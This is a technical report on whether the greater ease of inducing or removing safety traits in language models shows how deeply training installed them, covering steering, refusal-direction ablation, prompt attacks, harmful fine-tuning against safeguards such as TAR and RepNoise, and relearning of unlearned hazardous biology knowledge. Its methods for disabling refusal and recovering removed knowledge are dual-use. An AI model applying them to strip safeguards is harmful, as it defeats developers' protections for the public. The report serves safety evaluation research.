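# Asymmetry between inducing and removing safety-relevant traits as evidence of how deeply training installed them

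## What it means to push a model toward or away from a disposition

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training gives such models fairly regular tendencies. For example, a commercial chat model normally declines to help with a bombing, tries to get facts right and stays civil. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these tendencies after training, and they often find one direction easier than the other. Some treat this difference as evidence of how deeply training installed a tendency, and conclude that one that gives way under a light push must have been shallow. Whether that reasoning holds depends on how "tendency", "push" and "depth" are defined, and the literature uses all three words loosely.

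### Where dispositions come from

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between its units, to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly and does little else. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given a quiz question may continue with another one, because quiz questions often appear one after another in its training text. More important for safety, base models have no particular disposition to refuse a dangerous request, as Millière (2025) points out in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. If instructions for making a poison are a likely continuation, the base model tends to produce them.

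Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. Next comes preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization takes less compute because it doesn't use a reward model. As *WildTrace* (2026) describes, each training item contains a question, a preferred answer and a less preferred one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Developers then often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model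 attempts tasks such as mathematics or coding and a program checks the results.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, since predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves. If this is right, post-training mostly makes some available traits likely and others unlikely, and a civil chat model can still simulate a malicious character.

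A disposition, or trait, is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. One rude answer does not show that a model is disposed to rudeness, and neither does the ability to be rude on request. Researchers therefore give the model a set of test prompts and score its answers. They either measure how often a behavior occurs, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, or have a second model rate each answer, often from 0 to 100.

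Four dispositions come up repeatedly. Refusal is the tendency to decline requests that could lead to harm. Developers want this tendency, but they count refusal of harmless requests as a fault. Millière defines honesty as the disposition to give accurate information in appropriate contexts, which leaves room for fiction when a user asks for it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. It also defines "evil", which could more plainly be called malice, as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans".

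### Four cases, and the trouble with names

Inducing a disposition means making a model show it more strongly, and removing it means making the model show it less, starting in both cases from the model as trained. Either change can be applied to a trait developers want or to one they don't, which gives four cases to compare.

| | Inducing | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted trait (refusal of harmful requests) | A chat model that refuses most harmful requests comes to refuse more of them | The same model begins to comply |
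| Unwanted trait (malice) | A civil model turns hostile | A model with some hostility loses it |

Raising refusal and lowering malice both push a model further in the direction safety training already moved it, while lowering refusal and raising malice push it back. So although the wording is the same, a finding that a trait is easier to remove than to induce is bad news for safety when the trait is refusal and good news when it is malice.

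Whether an intervention removes a trait or induces its opposite is partly a choice of description. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful test requests, and an intervention lowers that number to 20. A researcher could report that the intervention removed refusal or that it induced compliance. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its attacks on refusal-trained models as attempts to elicit compliance. If $s$ is the refusal score, the compliance score is roughly $100 - s$, so switching from one score to the other turns "removal is easier than induction" into "induction is easier than removal" without changing the facts.

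A claim of asymmetry holds under this renaming only if it states where the model started and where the push took it. "From this chat model, the same push moves behaviour further toward the base model's than away from it" means the same thing under either name. The starting point also affects what inducing refusal involves. In a base model, it means building up a tendency that is barely present. In a finished chat model, it means strengthening one that is already strong, and in a model that someone has stripped of its refusals, it means restoring one. There is no reason to expect these three experiments to take the same effort.

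Dispositions also rarely have exact opposites. A fall in refusal does not guarantee a matching rise in compliance, because a response that does not refuse may be an evasion or gibberish rather than a competent harmful answer. Similarly, a less malicious model is not necessarily a kinder one. Millière argues that many successful attacks exploit a conflict between norms that training instilled side by side, chiefly helpfulness and harmlessness, by getting the model to act on one at the expense of the other. If so, an attack that seems to remove refusal may instead be appealing strongly to helpfulness, and the disposition to refuse could be intact but outweighed in that conversation.

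### What each kind of pressure changes

Researchers can push a model toward or away from a disposition by prompting, steering or fine-tuning it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's behaviour to a path across a landscape. A prompt changes where the path starts, steering deflects it along the way, and fine-tuning reshapes the landscape.

Steering acts on activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network while it processes a particular text. To build a steering vector, researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that do not, average the activations at some layer over each group, and subtract:

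$$v = \text{mean activation (trait shown)} - \text{mean activation (trait absent)}$$

During generation, the researchers add $\alpha v$ to the activations at that layer. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward the trait and a negative one pushes it away, while the size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The weights don't change, so the model returns to its original behavior when the researchers stop adding the vector.

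Prompts change only the text that the model reads, so their effect ends with the conversation. They can be plain instructions, descriptions of a character to play, or strings found effective by automated search. Prompting requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the one method that ordinary users of a closed commercial system can always use.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, alters the weights by training the model further on new examples. The change carries over into every later conversation until further training removes it. Some methods update all the weights, while others, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), learn a compact correction to them. Ostermann and colleagues rate fine-tuning as hard to reverse, whereas a prompt or a steering vector is trivial to withdraw.

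In unlearning, developers train a model to lose some knowledge or behaviour, such as information useful for biological weapons. Testers then try to bring it back, often with a small amount of further training. If the lost material returns after far less training than it would take to teach from scratch, the unlearning probably hid it and left most of it in place.

These kinds of pressure overlap more than the landscape picture suggests. A layer of the network computes, in outline, $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the incoming activation, $W$ a matrix of weights and $b$ a constant offset. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes the modified layer as

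$$(W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of the change. Fine-tuning a layer alters both $W$ and $b$, LoRA alters $W$ through its compact correction, and steering alters only $b$. So a steering vector amounts to a very restricted edit of the model, one that shifts the activation by the same amount whatever the input. The shared algebra does not supply a shared unit, though: nothing in it converts a vector's length into a number of training examples.

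### Five senses of depth

The word "depth" does at least five jobs in this literature, and each deserves its own name.

Token depth is how far into a response the effect of safety training reaches. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow when it changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce an opening such as "I cannot". They compare the aligned model with its base model at each position of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In an extreme case they construct, a harmful answer can begin with only one token, and training has cut that token's probability to zero, but the rest of the answer still has a probability of one once the token is there. The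 whole answer then has a probability of zero, so the model looks perfectly safe, yet anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats this shallowness as an established property of current models, although *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in stages can extend the suppression of unsafe text well past the opening.

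Representational spread is how many layers, and how many separate directions in activation space, carry the trait. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) finds, for instance, that when a system prompt assigns the model a personality, the resulting shifts in its safety behaviour are associated with a small subspace rather than diffuse change. A trait carried by few directions is easy to steer. That alone does not show that training installed it weakly, because a network might store a very well-learned distinction compactly.

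Reversal cost is the amount of data or computing needed to undo a disposition. Qi and colleagues mention it at the end of their paper as another dimension of depth, a model's ability to keep its safety properties after further adaptation. Persistence is the complementary measure of how much of the disposition remains after a stated amount of contrary pressure. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses "persistence" in nearly this way, for robustness against both hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning. The proposal that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when trained further, is a claim about reversal cost.

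Traits can enter a model at different stages of training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in activation space that tracks how far a model is behaving as its default Assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches, so at least part of the Assistant's character predates post-training. Other traits enter later. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), for example, finds that an internal feature that holds back cultural knowledge arises during preference training. In announcing its *persona selection model*, Anthropic notes that developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025, and asks whether models with longer post-training will remain as persona-like as earlier ones.

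Finally, breadth is how widely a disposition generalises beyond the situations in which the model learned it. Jagadeesh and colleagues test for it by rewarding good conduct in health conversations and then checking whether conduct improves elsewhere. Millière uses "shallow" to mean lacking breadth. He objects that current methods teach safe responses to particular kinds of prompt but supply no general mechanism for handling the rest. Qi and colleagues use the same word for a fact about token positions, so readers could easily think the two papers measure the same thing.

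A trait can be deep in one sense and shallow in another. When Qi and colleagues extended the token depth of a chat model's refusals, the model became much harder to attack through the opening words of its responses but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows a trait through successive generations of models, the trait's outward expression faded faster than its trace in the activations. A disposition that entered in pretraining might be hard to reverse and still yield to a one-line prompt, because a prompt can change what the model does next without reversing the disposition.

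### From asymmetry to depth

This report examines the inference that if comparable pressure moves a trained model's safety disposition much further in one direction than in the other, the difference shows how deeply safety training installed that disposition.

Versions of this inference are common, though rarely stated so directly. Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, observed them drifting out of character in long conversations, and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to that persona. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sort traits by whether a model shows them unprompted, shows them once steered, or resists the standard procedure. One of their two models had more traits in the first and last of these groups, and they describe it as if post-training had "committed more strongly toward and against particular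 dispositions". Jagadeesh and colleagues found that harmful character prompts degraded their specially trained model less than a comparison model, while a helpful prompt improved both about equally. They take this as a sign that the training made good traits harder to dislodge.

The inference from asymmetry to depth holds only if the two pushes are comparable in strength and the scale leaves room for movement in both directions, which it doesn't when a model already refuses nearly everything. The pressure must also test the kind of depth the conclusion is about. A steering result, for example, is much more direct evidence of how widely a trait is spread through a model's representations than of the stage of training at which it entered. Finally, the asymmetry must result from safety training in particular. Jagadeesh and colleagues concede that their fine-tuning result may not meet this last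 condition. They compared their model with one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from large amounts of reinforcement learning in general, whatever the rewards were for.

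## Comparing pushes in opposite directions

Comparing a push toward a trait with a push away from it requires a scale for the trait and a unit for the push. A poor choice of either can make a model appear asymmetric when it is not.

### Room on the scale

Suppose the probability that a model shows a trait, such as refusing a harmful request, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+d)}}$$

where $b$ is the model's baseline tendency and $d$ is the dose, the amount of pressure applied. A positive dose pushes toward the trait and a negative one pushes away. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. With $b = 3$ and no push, the model refuses 95.3% of the time. A dose of +2 raises that to 99.3%, and a dose of −2 lowers it to 73.1%. Equal pushes have produced a gain of 4 percentage points and a loss of 22, so refusal looks more than five times easier to remove than to strengthen.

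The cause is saturation, meaning that the score starts so close to its maximum that a further push in that direction can barely raise it. Developers train chat models toward high refusal and low malice, so finished models usually start near one end of the scale, where saturation makes safety look easy to undo.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, distinguish a model that fails to move because it has little room from one that resists despite having plenty. They gave six models statements of principle to follow, then asked them yes-or-no questions about 32 traits. One small model started almost completely saturated on openness. But their index divides movement by the full length of the scale, so a nearly saturated model can't score well in the direction where it lacks room. After a single statement, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored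 0.22 on average toward the named traits and 0.56 away from them. Some of that gap may come from where the model started.

Log-odds remove the illusion. The log-odds of a probability are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + d$$

so in the example they go from 3 to 5 under one push and from 3 to 1 under the other, two units each way. A real asymmetry would be a difference in how far one unit of dose moves the log-odds in each direction.

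Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) built a test on this scale in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked models which of two groups of people to save, first with no cue, then with a cue favouring one group, then with the same cue favouring the other. In their worked example, a model chooses the young over the old in 60% of trials. A cue for the young raises that share to 80%, while a cue for the old raises the old group's share only from 40% to 45%. The shifts in log-odds are 0.98 and 0.20, so the asymmetry remains after the correction.

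Asymmetry was also common in their measurements. In many conditions the models had no detectable preference without a cue. Cues still moved them significantly further in one direction than the other in 44% of those conditions on the rescue task and 39% on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. Saturation cannot explain these cases, because the models started mid-scale. The strength of the baseline preference accounted for at most 17% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. If asymmetry appears even where training left no visible preference, it is weak evidence on its own that training installed a trait deeply.

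Another common correction divides each change by the room that remains. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. If a behaviour's rate goes from $r$ to $r'$, the paper reports $(r'-r)/(1-r)$. This suits the paper's aim of comparing increases across behaviours with different starting rates, but it overcorrects when used to compare opposite directions. In the refusal example, the upward push uses 86% of the room above the baseline and the downward push uses 23% of the room below it, so refusal looks nearly four times easier to strengthen than to remove, even though the pushes are equal.

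Log-odds can only be calculated from a probability, but many trait scores are a judge model's ratings from 0 to 100. An average malice rating of 50 could mean that every answer is mildly hostile, or that half are vicious and the rest are civil. Researchers can convert ratings into a rate by calculating the share of answers beyond a cut-off. Domingues and colleagues count a coherent answer as misaligned if its alignment rating is below 30, and they repeat the analysis with cut-offs from 10 to 50 because the rate depends on the cut-off.

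Rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem, since their log-odds are infinite. Blandfort and colleagues add half a count to each outcome, a standard fix that keeps the result finite. But the result then depends on the number of test prompts. A model that refuses 100 of 100 requests gets log-odds of 5.3, and the same model refusing 1,000 of 1,000 gets 7.6. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the true rate. Refusing 100 of 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as about 97%, or log-odds of 3.5. A better approach is to add harder or more ambiguous requests that the model refuses only sometimes.

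Pooling very different prompts can also bring the distortion back. Suppose half the requests have baseline log-odds of 6 and the other half have baseline log-odds of 0. Raising every request's log-odds by 2 from its baseline shifts the log-odds of the pooled rate by +1.7, while lowering them by 2 shifts it by −0.9. Sampling each prompt many times and computing its log-odds separately avoids this.

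### Matching the dose

In steering, the dose is the length of the vector, so adding and subtracting the same vector gives equal doses in opposite directions. The later layers may not respond equally to both, though. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a test of this on a small Gemma model. Some weak positive pushes improved its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and reversing them erased the gain or turned it into a loss.

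Steering more strongly also does not always produce more of the trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours. Trait scores typically rose with the strength of the vector, peaked and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout. The study tested only positive strengths. If the effect peaks at a different strength in the negative direction, which direction appears easier could depend on the strength a researcher chooses.

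A weak response to steering may also come from a poor vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors for 36 datasets, each built from 250 pairs of prompts, and finds that steering works better when the differences within the pairs point in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the geometry of the activations predicts steering success, which it measures with multiple-choice answers. Bas and Novak, who scored free text, found no relation between success and the distance between positive and negative examples. Vector quality matters most when researchers compare different traits or build a separate vector for each direction, and less when they only flip the sign of one vector.

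Matching fine-tuning runs by number of examples or training steps doesn't make opposite pushes equal, because ordinary training changes a model more when the model gives the target answer a lower probability. In the logistic example, one demonstration of refusal raises $b$ in proportion to $1-p$, or 0.047, while one demonstration of compliance lowers it in proportion to $p$, or 0.953. The first compliance example therefore moves the model about 20 times as far as the first refusal example. Converting to log-odds doesn't remove the difference, because $b$ itself changes by different amounts. An experiment that trains a chat model on 100 refusals and a copy of it on 100 harmful answers will tend to find removal easier, however thoroughly the developers trained the original.

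Researchers could instead stop each push once the model's outputs reach a set Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's. This would put steering, prompts and fine-tuning on one scale, but the scale is also biased by direction. In the example, the push of +2 produces a divergence of 0.028 and the push of −2 produces 0.273, so matching on divergence would allow a larger shift in log-odds toward refusal than away from it.

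For prompts, the dose might be the number of instructions or the effort of an automated search. Che and colleagues count passes through the network, so they can compare searching for a prompt with tampering with a model's activations or weights. Tampering took fewer passes than the leading prompt attacks. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 83% of the time. If researchers search at length for a way around refusal but write only one sentence to strengthen it, the two doses are very different.

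No single unit solves all of this. A sensible study reports at least two and checks whether the easier direction stays the same.

### One result or a whole curve

Even with a fixed dose, small experimental choices can reverse a conclusion. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers toward random noise. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) suppresses knowledge relevant to biological weapons, then trains the model against simulated attempts to recover it. TAR's developers claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

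Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' own attacks on TAR, five times each, with different random seeds. Before any attack, the model scored about 25% on a four-option biology test, which is what guessing would give. The developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. The best of the five new runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the model's score before TAR. For RepNoise, shuffling the order of the training examples was enough to make some attacks succeed. Using standard training software and slightly changing the settings made recovery even more reliable.

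The way testers asked the questions also affected the score. An earlier version of TAR scored at chance when they used the benchmark's plain format. It scored above 45%, without any attack, when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A researcher who used only the first format would have set the baseline far too low, which would have distorted every later estimate of how far the model moved.

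Averages can be as misleading as single runs. The mean reported for TAR covers 28 attacks, but 20 of these were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. Only two used LoRA, the compact form of fine-tuning, and both defeated the safeguard. Security depends on the worst case. An average might be evidence of depth, but only if the attacks fairly represent the pressures of interest.

Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstands an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim of asymmetry needs two such ratings, one for inducing the trait and one for removing it, with comparable tools and time.

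A curve of effect against dose is better than either rating. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) point out in *TamperTest* that testing a model only before and after an attack gives the same result whether it fails at step 50 or holds for 400 steps, so they test models every 100 steps. With a curve for each direction, researchers can compare the doses that produce the same change in log-odds, see whether the ranking of the two directions changes along the curves, and exclude doses that make the text incoherent. Miehling and colleagues plotted such curves for prompts and found that adding instructions usually increased the effect but eventually weakened it in some models. Testing only one large dose could have missed the point at which the prompts worked best.

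### Checking what else changed

A push is selective if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves others unchanged. Without this condition, strengthening refusal is trivial, because a model that refuses everything passes every test that uses only harmful requests. A fair comparison therefore checks whether the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal) when refusal goes up, and whether its answers still make sense when refusal goes down.

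Che and colleagues build selectivity into their score for unlearning. Let $K$ be accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and $U$ a combined score for general ability. If $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the model after unlearning, the score is

$$S = \frac{[K(M)-K(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{K(M)-K(\text{chance})}$$

A score of 1 means that accuracy on hazardous knowledge has fallen to chance with no loss elsewhere. One method reduced biology accuracy from 70% to 25%, roughly chance, but scored only 0.17 because the model's conversation rating also fell, from 0.78 to 0.13 out of 1. Another method reduced biology accuracy almost as much, to 26%, but scored 0.96 because it did little other harm.

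Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by general ability at each point of an attack and add up the results over time. TAR came last of the 11 models they tested. It stayed safe throughout, but mostly because it could no longer do much. Their measure equates safety with wrong answers to biology questions, so a small model that never learned much biology scores as safe even without a safeguard. This may help explain why an undefended model with 1.7 billion parameters came second.

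### Six explanations for an asymmetry

Suppose a researcher tries both to strengthen and to weaken a chat model's tendency to refuse, and finds one easier than the other. At least six explanations could account for this, and several may be true at once.

The first is the depth of the training, meaning how hard it is to reverse. Pressure against refusal should move the log-odds of refusal less than equal pressure toward it if training installed refusal deeply, and more if refusal is shallow. Either pattern should change with the amount or kind of safety training, and should not appear in a model without that training.

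An asymmetry caused by saturation should disappear in log-odds or when the test starts mid-scale. A high baseline $b$ still helps, because it takes more pressure to bring refusal down to 50%. That protection comes from the size of $b$ and exists even when the model responds equally to pushes in both directions.

Training may also have installed a removable gate, a mechanism that blocks a behaviour and leaves the ability behind it intact. One test, from Qi and colleagues, is whether training on unrelated data restores the ability, which should not happen if the safeguard had really removed it. Yet training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful question-answering, and TAR's model largely recovered its biology score after training on text that its developers had chosen as safe to retain. A gate may be as easy to put back as to remove, so it doesn't by itself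 imply an asymmetry. But if training installed a gate, easy removal reveals little about how thoroughly it changed the underlying behaviour.

Another possible explanation is elasticity, a model's tendency to revert toward its pretrained state. If so, further training should weaken refusal, even on data unrelated to safety, and strengthen traits that pretraining already favoured. Steering and prompts don't change the weights, so elasticity gives no firm basis for predicting their effects.

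One outcome may also be easier to reach because more changes to the model produce it. To refuse well, a model must recognise harmful requests, decline them and still answer harmless ones. Few changes improve all of this and many disrupt it, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil refusal than to improve it. The same effect can make safety training look deeper than it is. Consistent and competent malice also requires specific behaviour, so a civil model might be hard to make malicious only because few changes would do it. Testing random vectors of the same length, or fine-tuning on irrelevant data, would show how much an undirected push achieves.

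Finally, the push may have damaged the model's general ability. Domingues and colleagues flag any result in which misalignment rises and general ability falls by more than five percentage points. The model that appeared most susceptible to emergent misalignment had lost 6.7 points, so damage may account for part of its score. Another model lost 5.9 points but showed only moderate misalignment, which suggests that damage does not explain everything. Domingues and colleagues also train control models on the same prompts with good answers. If the controls stay well behaved, the misalignment comes from the content of the bad answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

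The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that refuses most harmful requests. The last column covers knowledge that developers have tried to unlearn.

| Explanation | Steering | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Relearning after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep installation | Removing refusal takes longer vectors than strengthening it by the same log-odds | Removal takes more search than strengthening | Removal takes more training at a matched dose | Knowledge returns about as slowly as in a model that never had it |
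| Saturation | Asymmetry vanishes in log-odds or from a mid-scale start | Same | Same, once the doses match | Scores already at chance cannot fall, so only recovery shows |
| Removable gate | A small, specific push releases competent answers | A change of format or framing may bypass refusal | A little training works, even on harmless data | Knowledge returns quickly, even with unrelated text |
| Pull toward pretraining | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Neutral training weakens refusal | Pretrained knowledge returns faster than knowledge added later |
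| Targets of unequal size | Random vectors weaken refusal more often than they improve it | Many unrelated prompts weaken refusal | Many kinds of data weaken refusal, few improve it | Lost knowledge needs specific data to return |
| General damage | Refusal and coherence fall together | Little effect, since prompts leave the model intact | Refusal and general ability fall together | General ability falls and recovers along with the knowledge |

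No single column in the table distinguishes all six explanations. Steering cannot test the pull toward pretraining, and a rapid change under fine-tuning could reflect a gate, elasticity or shallowness. Using several kinds of pressure helps, but their results may overlap. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 models that had undergone unlearning, and three components accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. The main division was between hostile fine-tuning and all the other attacks. After one prompt attack, a second may therefore add little information, while fine-tuning adds more. All 65 models were derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the pattern may differ in other models.

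In the same experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, so fine-tuning could serve as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. In a talk about the work, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Stephen Casper describes the aim as assessing "how deeply aligned models are". *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* warns against relying on one kind of pressure, because users who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal representations far more easily than they can retrain it. A model hardened specifically against fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to those changes.

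### How far an asymmetry should shift belief

Since several explanations predict an asymmetry, finding one is only as informative as it would be surprising without deep training. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{depth}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{depth})}{P(\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{depth})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{rival})}$$

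The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose a researcher considers deep installation and saturation equally likely, and gives a certain asymmetry a probability of 0.8 under depth and 0.6 under saturation. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. Because the asymmetry is almost as likely under saturation as under depth, observing it raises the probability of depth from 50% to only about 57%.

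Now suppose the researcher has a reference model that differs only in the safety training in question. The researcher gives both models the same pushes from similar baselines and looks for an asymmetry in the trained model that the reference model lacks. This result might have a probability of 0.7 under depth and 0.1 under saturation, since saturation should affect both models. The likelihood ratio is 7, which raises the probability of depth to 88%. Even if depth is the right explanation, this result is less likely than the first, but it is much stronger evidence for depth.

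These figures assume only one rival. If all six explanations start out equally likely and each of the five rivals gives the stricter result a probability of 0.1, the probability of the depth explanation rises from 17% to 58%, well short of the 88% calculated with one rival. Controlling for damage and target size would make the result less likely under those two explanations and so raise the 58% figure.

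Repeating a weak test helps only if each repetition adds new information. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise a probability of 50% to 70%. If three prompt attacks succeed for the same reason, the probability would stay much closer to 57%, its value after one result.

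## Steering refusal on and off

In many chat models, a single steering vector can make the model refuse harmless requests or stop it from refusing harmful ones. Some later studies report that turning refusal off takes a smaller edit than turning it back on, though the earlier results had suggested that the two were equally easy.

### The refusal direction

Researchers build this vector in the usual way, by subtracting average activations. They contrast harmful requests with harmless ones and usually read the activations just before the reply begins. Scaled to a length of one, the result is the refusal direction:

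$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

Two edits use it. Addition is ordinary steering, and ablation deletes whatever part of the activation $h$ lies along $r$:

$$h' = h+\alpha r \qquad\qquad h' = h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction whose ablation stopped refusals of harmful requests and whose addition caused refusals of harmless ones. This is evidence about representational spread, because it shows that a very narrow edit can disable refusal. The study did not retrain the models, so it does not estimate how much training it would take to reverse refusal.

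Ablation and addition can differ in size, though. Suppose $h\cdot r$ averages 10 on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones. Adding $8r$ moves an average harmless request from 2 to 10, the harmful average. Ablation moves an average harmful request from 10 to 0, which is a larger change and ends below the harmless average. Researchers also tend to apply the two edits in different places. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) ablates at every layer but adds at only one. If ablation then works better than addition, the reason may be that it was the larger edit.

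Flipping the sign of $\alpha$ at a single layer gives a fairer comparison. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steer this way in both directions and trace how the effect travels through the network. In three models, about 10% of the connections after the steered layer reproduced 85% of the effect, while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

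### One direction or several

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as missing information or a task beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Any two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until both neared 100%. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details. A likely explanation, from Cheng and colleagues, is that different vectors act through largely the same connections in the model. They built vectors by three methods and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections that carried each vector's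 effect overlapped by about 90% or more.

So inducing refusal by addition is poorly selective and causes over-refusal. A gentler intervention may avoid this but achieve less. For example, Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that adding a harm-related direction back into a model under attack restored only some of its refusals.

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal better. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed every kind of refusal.

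These experiments cannot settle whether refusal is easier to induce or to remove. The main test set has equal numbers of requests that the model handles correctly and incorrectly, so refusal and over-refusal both start at 50%. This mid-scale start does not rule out saturation, because the 50% comes from pooling requests that the model refuses by default with requests that it answers, and saturation may still affect each group.

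Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if using more vectors, up to $t$, makes it easier both to induce and to suppress, after which control levels off. They count a steered response as a success only if it's coherent. In two small models, one direction was enough both to induce refusal of harmless requests and to suppress refusal of harmful ones. Safety refusal therefore looks symmetric in the number of directions needed, at least with the best settings for each edit, though the two edits may have needed different steering strengths.

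Unlike with safety refusal, ablating the safety direction did little when a prompt told the model to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues then built new vectors by contrasting refusing and agreeing replies to the same harmless questions, but even five directions did not give reliable control. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effect of adding directions levelled off at about three, and ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ablation changed refusals but damaged coherence. Part of the difference from safety refusal may come from how they built the vectors, since the safety vector came from contrasting prompts and the new ones from contrasting replies.

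Raw percentages can also exaggerate an asymmetry. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for components of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable features. Switching off the 250 features most associated with harmful content cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55%. Holding the same features at the level they usually reach on harmful requests made the model refuse only 8 of 50 harmless questions, or 16%. By raw percentages, removal looks nearly three times as easy, with a drop of 45 points against a gain of 16.

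Most of that difference disappears on the log-odds scale. With half a count added to each outcome, the shift is 3.5 for removal and 3.0 for induction. This assumes that there were 20 harmful requests, which fits the reported percentages, and that the model refused none of the 50 harmless questions beforehand. Neither figure is precise, because both starting rates are at the end of the scale. The two edits also weren't matched in strength. Still, the data offer little support for a large asymmetry.

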